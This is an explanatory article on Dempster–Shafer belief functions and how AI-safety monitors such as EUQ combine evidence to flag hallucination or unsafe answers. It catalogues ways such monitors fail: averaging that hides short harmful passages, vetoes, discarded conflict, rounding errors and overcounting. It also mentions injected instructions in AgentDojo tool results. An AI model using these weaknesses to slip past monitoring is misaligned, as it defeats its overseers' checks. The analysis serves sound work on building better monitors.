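# How combining conflicting evidence can mislead monitors of AI models

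## Monitors that combine evidence, and the belief functions they use

In AI safety, a monitor is a procedure that scores a model's answer for problems such as invented facts, unsafe instructions or deception, either while the model produces the answer or just after. Some monitors rely on one signal, while others collect several pieces of evidence about the same answer and need a rule for combining them. A small family of monitors uses the rule from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics in which a piece of evidence can partly support a claim and leave the rest of the question open. These monitors raise an alarm when the pieces of evidence contradict each other or when there is hardly any evidence at all. Mathematicians and engineers have disagreed about the rule since 1979, mostly over how it treats conflicting evidence, and a monitor that uses it may have the same faults.

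### From a question about a chair to an alarm

POPE tests vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, for hallucination, meaning here an answer that does not match the picture. A typical question is "Is there a chair in the image?" The harder version of POPE asks about objects that are absent from the picture but often appear beside the things in it. The picture is then evidence for "no", but the fact that these objects often appear together is evidence for "yes".

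The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network converts the picture, the question and the answer so far into a long list of numbers called features. A final layer computes a separate weighted sum of the features for each token in the vocabulary. These sums are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The probability of token k is exp(hₖ) divided by the sum of exp(hₗ) over all tokens l, where hₖ is the logit of token k.

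Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, built a monitor called EUQ that reads a model's features just before they become logits. It treats each feature as evidence for or against each possible output. For every token, it computes a conflict score (CF), meant to rise when strong evidence for an output meets strong evidence against it, and an ignorance score (IG), meant to rise when there is little evidence. Each score for a whole answer is the mean over its tokens. EUQ needs no training, and computing CF takes about 0.001 seconds on an example that the model takes 0.1 seconds to answer. Methods that sample ten answers and compare them took about 0.9 seconds. EUQ needs access to the model's internals, so customers who can use a closed model only through a company's interface cannot run it.

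*Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier monitor that used only conflict and took the largest value over the tokens instead of the mean. In one case, a model mistook something in the picture for a chair and so chose the wrong answer. For part of the evaluation, the researchers set the threshold so that about 8 per cent of sound answers would trigger the alarm.

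Averaging scores can hide a short bad passage in a long text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by taking the maximum instead. But taking the maximum can make false alarms more likely. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that ten independent chances of a false alarm, at 5 per cent each, give a 40 per cent chance of at least one.

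In both hallucination papers, the researchers only compare the monitor's flags with the correct answers. In deployment, a person or a system has to act on each flag. Gao describes an operator who deploys a score, a way of aggregating it and a threshold. A score above the threshold may stop the run, escalate the request or call in a person. Kramár's group at Google DeepMind, whose findings informed the monitors now running on Gemini, tested a two-stage monitor on users' requests. A probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) clears requests with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a language model judges the rest. The language model had to look at fewer than 10 per cent of requests, and the pair still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) suggests further uses for a flag raised before the first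 word of an answer, such as blocking a medical or legal reply or starting a document search. In all seven models tested, however, adjusting the activations that a probe had flagged failed to correct the answer.

Researchers usually grade monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve. It has a plain meaning. Draw one bad answer and one good answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the bad one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

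AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a bad answer and S⁻ that of a good one. If two bad answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the bad answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC does not measure how a monitor performs at any particular threshold, though, and an alarm needs one. Gao monitored an agent on AgentDojo, a test that plants malicious instructions in the results of the agent's tools. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent attempted something unsafe.

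### Two ways to arrive at 0.5

Suppose now that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The picture may contain a clear sign that the object is a chair and an equally clear sign that it is a bench, or it may be too dark to show anything relevant. The probability is the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues similarly note that a probability of 0.5 for a light bulb being "on" may mean that the bulb really is as likely to be on as off, or that nobody knows its state.

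The ambiguity arises in the last step of an ordinary classifier, as Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, showed. Let w⁺ be the total weight of the evidence for "yes" and w⁻ the total weight for "no". With two possible answers the classifier's probability of "yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(w⁻ − w⁺))

Only the difference between the totals enters the formula. Zero on each side gives 0.5, and so does five on each side.

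An operator may want to treat the two cases differently. Missing evidence is a reason to get more, such as a better photograph or a relevant document. If good evidence already points both ways, more of the same may not settle anything, and it may make more sense to find out which part of it is wrong. A monitor with one score and a middle band, like the two-stage arrangement for Gemini, treats both cases the same way.

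Belief functions are one of several remedies. Evidential deep learning, an older technique, also keeps a separate number for ignorance, but it requires engineers to replace the model's last layer and retrain. It also learns a single mass function for all the evidence, while EUQ builds one for each feature and so can measure how much the features conflict. *FLaG* (2026) also treats hallucination detection as aggregating evidence, but it uses a learned reliability score instead of belief functions.

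The mathematics of belief functions is much older than the AI models being monitored. Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, developed upper and lower probabilities and a rule for combining them in a series of articles in the 1960s. Later writers mostly cite the 1967 article. Glenn Shafer studied the series as a doctoral student and turned it into a general theory of evidence in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that the idea was to assign some portions of belief to single hypotheses and others only to groups of hypotheses. In 1979, Lotfi Zadeh published the counterexample that critics have cited ever since.

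### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a frame, written Θ, which is the full list of mutually exclusive hypotheses about a question. For a monitor, the simplest frame is {sound, faulty}, where "faulty" covers every way an answer can go wrong.

A mass function m divides one unit of belief among the subsets of the frame, with nothing on the empty set:

m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1, summing over all A ⊆ Θ

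A mass function on the frame {sound, faulty} can assign mass to three sets, {sound}, {faulty} and the whole frame. Mass on a set is the belief that the evidence supports assigning to that set but not to any smaller set within it. Mass on the whole frame therefore represents ignorance, and a mass function with all its mass there represents having no evidence.

Two further quantities follow from the masses. The belief in a set A adds up everything that supports A outright, and the plausibility of A adds up everything that does not contradict it:

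Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

The plausibility of A is also one minus the belief in the opposite of A. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much the evidence leaves undecided between A and its opposite.

Most of the monitors' work uses a very simple building block. A simple mass function supports one set A to degree s and leaves the rest on the frame:

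m(A) = s and m(Θ) = 1 − s

Shafer found the model for it in Bishop George Hooper's seventeenth-century writing on the testimony of witnesses. If we think a witness is reliable to degree 0.5, their report of an event justifies a belief of 0.5 that it happened. The other 0.5 stays uncommitted rather than counting against the event. If a second, independent witness of the same quality reports the same event, the probability that both are unreliable is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the belief rises to 0.75.

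Multiplying the uncommitted parts is the same as adding their logarithms, so Shafer defined the weight of evidence as

w = −ln(1 − s)

A support of 0.5 has weight 0.69. Two such supports for the same set have a combined weight of 1.39, which converts back to a support of 0.75. Certainty would have infinite weight. Adding weights makes the theory practical inside a large model, because a computer can sum thousands of them far faster than it can work through every subset of a large vocabulary.

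### Dempster's rule, worked through

When the sources support different sets, adding weights is no longer enough. Dempster's rule handles the general case. Multiply every mass of one source by every mass of the other, and give each product to the intersection of the two sets concerned. Some pairs of sets have no intersection. The total of their products is the degree of conflict, κ:

κ = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all B, C with B ∩ C = ∅

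The rule discards that total and rescales what remains so that it sums to one again, a step called normalisation:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [1 / (1 − κ)] × Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all B, C with B ∩ C = A

Suppose source 1 assigns a mass of 0.6 to "sound" and 0.4 to the whole frame, and source 2 assigns 0.5 to "faulty" and 0.5 to the whole frame. Multiplying each mass from source 1 by each mass from source 2 gives four products.

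| | Source 2: faulty, 0.5 | Source 2: frame, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1: sound, 0.6 | contradiction, 0.30 | sound, 0.30 |
| Source 1: frame, 0.4 | faulty, 0.20 | frame, 0.20 |

The conflict κ is therefore 0.30, which leaves 0.70. Dividing by 0.70 gives masses of 0.43 for sound, 0.29 for faulty and 0.29 for the whole frame (they don't sum to exactly one because of rounding). The belief that the answer is sound is 0.43 and its plausibility is 0.71. For faulty, the belief is 0.29 and the plausibility is 0.57. Scaling the two plausibilities to sum to one gives a probability of 0.56 for sound. The classifier formula gives the same 0.56 when it uses these two sources' weights, 0.92 for sound and 0.69 for faulty. Denœux proved that the probability from such a classifier is always the normalised plausibility of an underlying mass function.

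We can now distinguish the two ways of reaching 0.5. With no evidence on either side, all the mass is on the frame and κ is 0. With a weight of five on each side, κ is 0.987, and after normalisation "sound" and "faulty" each have just under 0.5 and the frame has 0.003. But we would also put 0.5 on each hypothesis if we knew that a fair coin had decided the matter. Strong disagreement therefore looks almost identical to a known even chance after normalisation, and only κ distinguishes them. A monitor meant to report conflict has to record κ before the combination rule discards it.

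If there is reason to doubt a source, the theory offers discounting. With α as the reliability of the source, between 0 and 1, the discounted masses are

m′(A) = α m(A) for every A other than Θ

m′(Θ) = α m(Θ) + (1 − α)

A source is unchanged at α = 1 and ignored at α = 0. If source 2 in the example is only half reliable (α = 0.5), its support for faulty falls to 0.25. Then κ falls to 0.15, and the result becomes sound 0.53, faulty 0.12 and frame 0.35. The formula doesn't provide a value for α. *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010), an exercise in merging reports about a suspected car bomb, sets the reliabilities at 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 as rough estimates of confidence in each source.

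### What the rule takes for granted

*The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) makes a respectable argument for the rule by proving that no other rule satisfies a short set of constraints and assumptions. The proof justifies using the rule only as far as those premises hold in the case at hand. In practice, three conditions matter.

The sources must be distinct. In Shafer's account, bodies of evidence are independent when their uncertainties are separate, as with two witnesses who have not spoken to each other. Suppose that source 2 in the example reports twice, through two detectors that share a flaw. The rule counts the repetition as new evidence, raises the support for faulty from 0.5 to 0.75, and gives final values of 0.27 for sound, 0.55 for faulty and 0.18 for the frame. The verdict changes from sound to faulty, even though the second report added no information. This is a concern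 for anyone who treats a network's features as evidence, because the features come from the same picture through the same layers. Denœux states that the model assumes these features are independent.

The frame must include the truth, an assumption that *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) calls the closed world. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, concedes that this assumption can be questionable and gives the example of risk analysis, where many industrial disasters happened because nobody had foreseen the scenario. The frame {sound, faulty} is safe because "faulty" covers everything that isn't sound, but a frame that lists particular faults or answers could omit the true one.

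All the sources must also be reliable. Denœux explains why using sets. If two sources each name a set that contains the answer, and we trust both, the answer lies in the intersection. If the sets do not overlap, at least one source is wrong, and it is more cautious to use the union. Dempster's rule always takes intersections. As κ approaches 1, it rescales an ever smaller remainder, and at κ = 1 it is undefined. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, held that independence is not enough to justify combining evidence, and that the sources must also derive from a common body of data free of conflict. A monitor that raises an alarm at high κ therefore relies on the rule when there is least reason to trust every source.

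## What Dempster's rule does when sources conflict strongly

In Zadeh's counterexample, two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three illnesses: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor puts a mass of 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour, while the second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. When Zadeh combined their opinions with Dempster's rule, the tumour came out as certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

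### Zadeh's two doctors

Each doctor supports two diagnoses, so there are four products to work out.

| | Doctor 2: concussion, 0.99 | Doctor 2: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: meningitis, 0.99 | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
| Doctor 1: tumour, 0.01 | contradiction, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

A tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors give any support, so only the last product doesn't combine conflicting diagnoses. The other three add up to κ = 0.9999. The rule discards them and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives the tumour a mass of 1.

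The result doesn't depend on the exact figures. *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* uses 0.9 and 0.1 and reaches the same certainty. Using 0.5 and 0.5 would too, and then the result hardly seems strange, because each doctor has narrowed the possibilities to two and only one diagnosis is on both lists. The certainty comes from the zero that each doctor gives to the other's main diagnosis.

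Replacing those zeros with very small numbers changes the result completely. In the table below, each doctor moves a little mass from their own main diagnosis to the other doctor's.

| Mass on the other doctor's diagnosis | κ | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9999 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.9979 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
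| 0.01 | 0.9803 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

With masses of 0.989, 0.001 and 0.01, the combined belief in a tumour falls from 1 to about 0.05. The result depends on whether a remote possibility is given 0.001 or 0.00001, and no doctor could tell by judgement which figure is right. κ doesn't help much either, since it stays above 0.98 in every row.

Critics still use the example against the rule. Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, call the result unacceptable for reliable AI systems and advise engineers to report κ as a warning instead of normalising by it. The advice is sound, but their replacement rule is less convincing. For each diagnosis, it keeps the smaller of the two possibility values the doctors assign. The smaller of 0.99 and 0 is 0, so a tumour would again be the only diagnosis left. Yet the paper lists meningitis and concussion as fully possible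 after the combination, which does not follow from its formula.

### Is the fault in the rule or in the doctors' numbers?

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the problem was how Zadeh modelled the situation. A doctor who gives concussion zero plausibility is declaring it impossible. If the first doctor really has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, the patient has a tumour, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. If neither doctor meant to go that far, the masses don't match their opinions.

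Discounting is one way to correct them. Suppose we consider each doctor 99 per cent reliable. The first doctor's masses become 0.9801 on meningitis, 0.0099 on a tumour and 0.01 on the whole frame, and the second doctor's change in the same way. This is enough to remove the paradox, because Dempster's rule now gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion, 0.015 to a tumour and 0.005 to the frame.

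*DSmT*, a paper promoting a rival theory of evidence, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original open. He did modify it, but the original doesn't need another solution. If the doctors are infallible about what they exclude, the rule's answer is correct, and if they are fallible, Zadeh's masses describe them wrongly. Haenni's reply therefore works for the two doctors, but it is less reassuring to an engineer whose sources are machines. We can ask a doctor what they meant by zero, but a classifier may output zero because of rounding or because its designers left out a category, and someone has to notice when that happens.

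Another defence starts from the fact that both doctors put all their mass on single diagnoses. In that case Dempster's rule is just a normalised product:

m₁₂(x) = m₁(x) m₂(x) / Σ m₁(y) m₂(y), summing over all diagnoses y

Bayes' rule gives the same formula if the diagnoses are equally likely at the start and the two examinations are independent given the illness. A Bayesian who accepted the doctors' zeros would be just as certain of the tumour. Bayesian statisticians guard against this by never giving a probability of zero to anything that might be true, a precaution called Cromwell's rule.

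Dezert and colleagues object that Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule give different results when the starting probabilities are unequal, as they usually are in practice. Suppose that before the examinations, meningitis and concussion each had a probability of 0.49 and a tumour had 0.02. Taking this into account, each doctor gives 0.989 to their own diagnosis, 0.001 to the other doctor's and 0.01 to a tumour. Bayes' rule multiplies the two doctors' probabilities for each condition, then divides by the condition's starting probability to avoid counting it twice. The tumour's probability comes out at 0.55 under Bayes' rule and 0.05 under Dempster's.

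The two rules differ only because both doctors' masses contain the same background knowledge. If each doctor reports only what the examination added, and the starting probabilities enter once as a third source, Dempster's rule also gives 0.55. Shafer therefore treats Bayesian conditioning as a special case of Dempster's rule. The Bayesian defence shows that Zadeh's result is not peculiar to belief functions. However, it doesn't make carelessly assigning zero to a hypothesis any safer, and it covers only sources that put all their mass on single hypotheses.

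Dezert and colleagues also tried to settle the matter by experiment. They used software to simulate a circuit with three lamps, one for each diagnosis, and two branches, one for each doctor. The first branch sent 32.5 milliamps through the first lamp, none through the second and 3.6 through the third. The other branch swapped the first two figures. With both branches switched on, the lamps' shares of the current were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the researchers concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But currents from two branches add up, so the circuit was bound to produce something close to an average. The result doesn't show what to believe about a patient when two doctors disagree.

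### A source that counts for nothing

In *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2012), Tchamova and Dezert gave an example that they consider more damaging than Zadeh's because it works at any level of conflict. The example has three hypotheses, A, B and C. The first source puts mass a on A and the rest on {A, B}. The second source puts b₁ on {A, B}, b₂ on the whole frame, and the remaining 1 − b₁ − b₂ on C.

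Everything that the first source supports excludes C, so the second source's support for C always produces a contradiction:

κ = 1 − b₁ − b₂

The rest of the second source's mass is on sets that contain both A and B, so intersecting them with the first source's sets leaves the first source's sets unchanged. Before normalisation, A has a mass of a(b₁ + b₂) and {A, B} has (1 − a)(b₁ + b₂). The rule divides both by 1 − κ, which equals b₁ + b₂, and the results, a and 1 − a, are the first source's original masses.

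Suppose A is meningitis, B is concussion and C is a tumour, with a = 0.6. If the second doctor puts 0.8 on a tumour, 0.1 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.1 on the whole frame, κ is 0.8. If the second doctor instead puts 0.1 on a tumour, 0.5 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.4 on the whole frame, κ is 0.1. In both cases, Dempster's rule gives 0.6 to meningitis and 0.4 to "meningitis or concussion", which is what the first doctor assigned, so the second doctor's evidence has no effect on the result.

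The first doctor can rule out a tumour regardless of what the others report. If a source gives a hypothesis zero plausibility, none of the sets it supports contains that hypothesis. Intersections with those sets can't contain it either, so its plausibility stays at zero through every later combination. Ten more doctors could each put 0.99 on a tumour, and κ would rise but the tumour's plausibility would still be zero.

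Tchamova and Dezert consider a defence of this result. If we fully trust the first doctor, we should remove the tumour from the frame. "Meningitis or concussion" is then the whole frame, so the second doctor no longer has an opinion and should not affect the result. They reject this defence because it lets the first doctor, who has only partial knowledge, overrule a colleague who is supposed to be equally reliable.

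That is a good objection to trusting the first doctor without reservation, but the masses in the example do exactly that. Haenni's reply works here too. If we discount the first doctor to a reliability of 0.9, the second doctor's opinion matters again:

| Second doctor's mass on a tumour | κ | Meningitis | Meningitis or concussion | Tumour | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
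| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Even without the veto, some sources may have no noticeable effect. In *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules*, Dezert, Smarandache and colleagues simulated a radar system following a cargo plane and a fighter that flew so close together they appeared as one track. At each scan, a classifier named the type of aircraft. The system put 0.95 on that type and 0.05 on the whole frame, so no source ever gave either type zero plausibility. It then combined this new evidence with all the earlier evidence.

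The true type changed from cargo to fighter three times, for 20, 10 and 5 seconds. Over 1,000 simulated runs, Dempster's rule took about 18 seconds to react to the first change, and it missed the fighter in most of the scans where one was present. The delay occurs because each report has a weight of −ln(0.05), or about 3, so twenty cargo reports in a row add up to about 60, and it takes about twenty fighter reports to match that. When the classifier was right only 75 per cent of the time, the beliefs were less extreme, and Dezert and colleagues found that the system reacted slightly to the changes.

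The simulation is not an entirely fair test of the rule, which assumes that all the evidence concerns one unchanging fact. An engineer who expects the fact to change should give old evidence less weight over time. But it is easy to build a monitor that weighs old and new evidence equally, and over a long conversation, a hundred harmless replies could then outweigh the first few harmful ones.

### Leaving the conflict on the empty set

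None of these replies resolves the complaint that the normalised masses don't show how much the sources conflict. In the undiscounted version of Tchamova and Dezert's example, the combined masses were identical in two cases, even though κ was 0.1 in one and 0.8 in the other.

Philippe Smets proposed leaving the contradictory products on the empty set. We multiply the masses as before but don't rescale them, so the mass on the empty set is κ. In Zadeh's example of the doctors, this gives 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on a tumour. Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, a reissued paper from 1992, recalls giving up normalisation during a discussion with Zadeh and Ronald Yager in 1980.

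Smets gives two arguments for the change. The first is that plausibility is supposed to be the greatest support a hypothesis could receive, so new information should not increase it. Normalisation can break this condition. In Zadeh's example, each doctor gives a tumour a plausibility of 0.01, but the combination gives it 1. Smets admits this argument depends on a particular definition of plausibility.

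His other argument concerns a random device that selects one of two belief functions. He requires that we get the same result whether we average the two and then update on a new fact, or update first and then average. He proves that this holds only if we don't redistribute the contradicted mass. But a Bayesian has good reason to reject the requirement, because ordinary conditioning doesn't meet it either. If the new fact fits one of the two belief functions better than the other, it also raises the probability that the device selected that one.

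According to Smets, the mass on the empty set may measure the contradiction in the evidence, or it may be belief that belongs to possibilities nobody thought to include in the frame. Zadeh's patient, for example, might have a fourth illness. El-Mahassni's *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination* shows why the second reading matters in practice. If sensors identify cyber attacks from a library of known types that engineers wrongly treat as complete, the system may mislabel a new attack as a known one.

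*Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) rejects this second reading. Conflict may mean that an expert made a mistake, and blaming the frame assumes that experts are never wrong. On this view we should normalise, because one expert's mistake is no reason to weaken our belief in the observations that agree. We can't tell from κ which explanation is right, because a missing illness and a mistaken doctor can produce the same value, but we can sometimes tell from the design of the frame. If a monitor uses the frame {sound, faulty}, there is no third possibility to leave out, so strong conflict must come from the sources.

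Smets's reply preserves the warning that the sources conflict, but it does much less to correct the diagnosis. The tumour still holds all the mass that isn't on the empty set, and Smets's own method for turning masses into betting probabilities divides by 1 − m(∅), which makes the tumour certain again. Smets thinks a high m(∅) should lead us to reconsider the evidence and discount the less reliable source, but he adds that this requires information from outside the model.

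Having many sources also causes a problem, because any mass that reaches the empty set stays there in every later combination. As Lefèvre and Elouedi point out in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, the mass on the empty set tends to 1 over a large number of combinations. This can happen even when the sources disagree only weakly. Suppose that 50 sources each support "sound" to degree 0.1 and another 50 each support "faulty" to degree 0.1. Any opposing pair has a conflict of only 0.01, but all 100 together have a conflict of 0.99.

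Engineers who prefer normalised masses can still record the conflict separately. A suitable measure from Shafer's theory is the weight of conflict, −ln(1 − κ), which is 9.2 for Zadeh's doctors. The weights from successive combinations add up, so a program can keep a running total while it normalises at each step.

### Total conflict, and rounding errors close to it

Dempster's rule is undefined when conflict is total (κ = 1), because normalisation would mean dividing zero by zero. This can happen even when neither source is certain of any one hypothesis. Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, give an example with four hypotheses. One source puts 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the third, while the other puts 0.2 on the second and 0.8 on the fourth. Each source rules out the hypotheses the other supports, so together they rule out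 all four. Adding a third source leaves the conflict total, whatever it supports. In general, conflict is total when, for every hypothesis, at least one source vetoes it by giving it zero plausibility.

If two sources together exclude every hypothesis on a complete frame, at least one of them is wrong. Dempster's rule assumes both are right, so it has no sensible result to return. The contradiction is in the inputs, but Tchamova and Dezert take this case as proof that the theory contradicts itself. They argue that it lets each source rule out hypotheses with absolute certainty, yet can't combine two sources that together rule out everything. Smets compares this to conditioning on an event of probability zero, for which probability theory has no natural solution either. His unnormalised version of the rule does return a result, which is a mass of 1 on the empty set. *About Updating* (2013)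 describes the same difference for learning a new fact. The unnormalised rule always applies, while the normalised one requires that the fact had some plausibility beforehand.

An undefined result is fairly harmless if the software catches it and raises an alarm. Conflict values just below 1 are riskier because the rule then divides by a very small number. Dezert and colleagues warn in the aircraft study that this magnifies rounding errors and makes the results unstable.

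Rounding can turn nearly total conflict into total conflict in a computer's calculation. Double-precision arithmetic, the usual standard for scientific computing, keeps about 16 significant digits. A simple mass function with a weight of evidence of 40 has a support of 1 − exp(−40), which is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1, so the computer rounds it to exactly 1. If one such source supports "sound" and another supports "faulty", the program computes κ = 1 and tries to divide zero by zero, although the correct answer is close to 0.5 for each. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format used to run many language models, a weight just over 6 is enough to cause this.

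Better programming can prevent most of these errors. For two simple mass functions with weights w₁ and w₂ that support opposite hypotheses,

1 − κ = exp(−w₁) + exp(−w₂) − exp(−w₁ − w₂)

A program that uses this formula works with the small quantities directly and doesn't subtract a number close to 1 from 1. The formula doesn't reduce the sensitivity shown in the table of Zadeh's doctors, because exact arithmetic gives the same jump from 0.05 to 1.

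### Five distinct faults

1. **Veto.** If one source gives a hypothesis zero plausibility, no later evidence can restore it. This can't happen while every source leaves some mass on the whole frame.
2. **Discarded conflict.** The normalised masses don't show how much the sources disagreed. The information is lost unless the program records κ or leaves it on the empty set.
3. **Insensitivity to one source.** The result can equal one source's opinion, or stay very close to it, although another source disagrees. A veto can cause this, and so can a large store of earlier evidence.
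4. **Numerical instability.** Near κ = 1, a tiny change in an input or a rounding error can reverse the verdict. At κ = 1 there is no result.
5. **Overcounting.** The rule treats shared information as new each time it appears, as with two detectors that have the same flaw or two doctors who rely on the same starting probabilities.

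## How a model's output layer is read as evidence

Denœux proved that the probabilities from a language model's output layer are exactly the normalised plausibilities we get by turning the features into simple mass functions and combining them with Dempster's rule. This holds even though nobody designed the layer to combine evidence. EUQ relies on this proof to compute a degree of conflict for a model trained in the ordinary way.

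### Two possible answers

Suppose the model can answer the question about the chair only with "yes" or "no". Its output layer multiplies each feature zᵢ by a coefficient βᵢ, fixed in training, and adds a constant β₀:

h = β₀ + Σ βᵢzᵢ

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h))

This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting one of two outcomes. Denœux divides the constant among the features. If feature i receives the share αᵢ, its signed weight of evidence is

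wᵢ = βᵢzᵢ + αᵢ

The shares add up to β₀, so the weights add up to h. A positive weight is evidence for "yes", a negative weight is evidence for "no", and a weight of zero is no evidence. Each feature's weight wᵢ gives a simple mass function that assigns mass 1 − exp(−|wᵢ|) to the answer the weight supports and the remaining mass to the whole frame.

Weights for the same answer add up, so we can total the positive weights as w⁺ and the sizes of the negative weights as w⁻. However many features there were, only two simple mass functions remain. One supports "yes" to degree 1 − exp(−w⁺), and the other supports "no" to degree 1 − exp(−w⁻). The only contradictory product comes from multiplying these two supports, so the degree of conflict is

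κ = (1 − exp(−w⁺)) (1 − exp(−w⁻))

Dempster's rule discards that product and divides what is left by 1 − κ. The plausibility of "yes" is then exp(−w⁻) / (1 − κ), and that of "no" is exp(−w⁺) / (1 − κ). When we scale the two plausibilities to sum to one, the factor 1 − κ cancels:

p(yes) = exp(−w⁻) / (exp(−w⁻) + exp(−w⁺)) = 1 / (1 + exp(w⁻ − w⁺))

Since w⁺ − w⁻ equals h, this is exactly the classifier's formula, however the constant is divided.

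If three features have weights of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.5, then w⁺ is 2.5, w⁻ is 1.5, and the probability of "yes" is 0.73. The table compares this case with three others in which w⁺ and w⁻ also differ by 1.

| w⁺ | w⁻ | Probability of "yes" | κ | Mass on the whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

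The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so it is the same in every row. κ also depends on their size, so as both totals grow, κ rises and the mass on the frame falls.

Denœux illustrated the distinction with data on 462 South African men, 160 of whom had had a heart attack. A logistic regression predicted heart attacks from age and LDL cholesterol. The weight for age changed sign at about 50 years and the weight for LDL at about 6.87. A man close to both values gives the classifier almost no evidence, while a young man with high LDL gives it evidence both for and against a heart attack. The predicted probability is close to 0.5 for both men.

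He also let the classifier withhold a verdict unless its belief in one outcome was above one half. Errors fell from 31.4 to 12.0 per cent of all cases, but 42.2 per cent of cases received no verdict. The ordinary classifier got about 46 per cent of those cases wrong, so most of its verdicts on them were little better than guesses. The mass function therefore contained useful information about which cases were hard. But the experiment used normalised masses, so it didn't test whether κ itself predicts mistakes.

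### Why the weights need a convention

Training fixes the coefficients βᵢ and the constant β₀, but not how the constant is divided among the features. The division does not affect the probability, but it can change κ completely.

Suppose a classifier has two features and β₀ = 0. For one picture, β₁z₁ is 3 and β₂z₂ is −2. The two features' shares of β₀ have to add up to zero, which many pairs of numbers do, such as 1 and −1.

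| α₁ | α₂ | w₁ | w₂ | Probability of "yes" | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 5 | −5 | 8 | −7 | 0.73 | 0.999 |

All three rows describe the same classifier and the same picture. The features either agree or contradict each other almost totally, depending on how we divide a constant of zero. Testing the classifier's answers could never show which row is right.

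Denœux chooses among them with the least commitment principle, which is the convention of choosing, among mass functions that fit equally well, the one that asserts least. It plays the same part for belief functions as the principle of maximum entropy does in probability theory. To apply it, he needs a measure of how much a mass function asserts, and he uses the sum of the squared weights of evidence over a data set. The shares that minimise this sum give

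wᵢ = βᵢ(zᵢ − μᵢ) + h̄ / I

Here μᵢ is the average value of feature i in the data set, I is the number of features, and h̄ is the value of h when every feature is at its average. A feature therefore counts as evidence mainly to the extent that it differs from its average. Each feature also gets an equal share of h̄, the classifier's general leaning towards one answer.

If β₁z₁ in the example averages 2.5 over the data set and β₂z₂ averages −2.5, the principle selects the first row of the table, and κ is 0. Both features favour "yes" slightly more than usual, so they do not conflict. If both averages are zero, the principle selects the second row, and κ is 0.82.

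This is a sensible convention, but κ still depends on two choices that have nothing to do with the model. The first is the measure of commitment, because Denœux squares the weights to make the calculation easy, and another power would generally give different weights. The second is the data set used to calculate the averages. Averages from photographs of living rooms may give a different degree of conflict for a picture of a chair than averages from street scenes, even though the model gives the same answer with the same probability.

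Engineers often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large coefficients meant to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. Denœux points out that in the last layer, this penalty is also a rough way to keep the squared weights of evidence small.

### From two answers to a whole vocabulary

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so each feature needs a separate weight for every token. With βᵢₖ as the coefficient that connects feature i to token k, the weight is

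wᵢₖ = βᵢₖzᵢ + αᵢₖ

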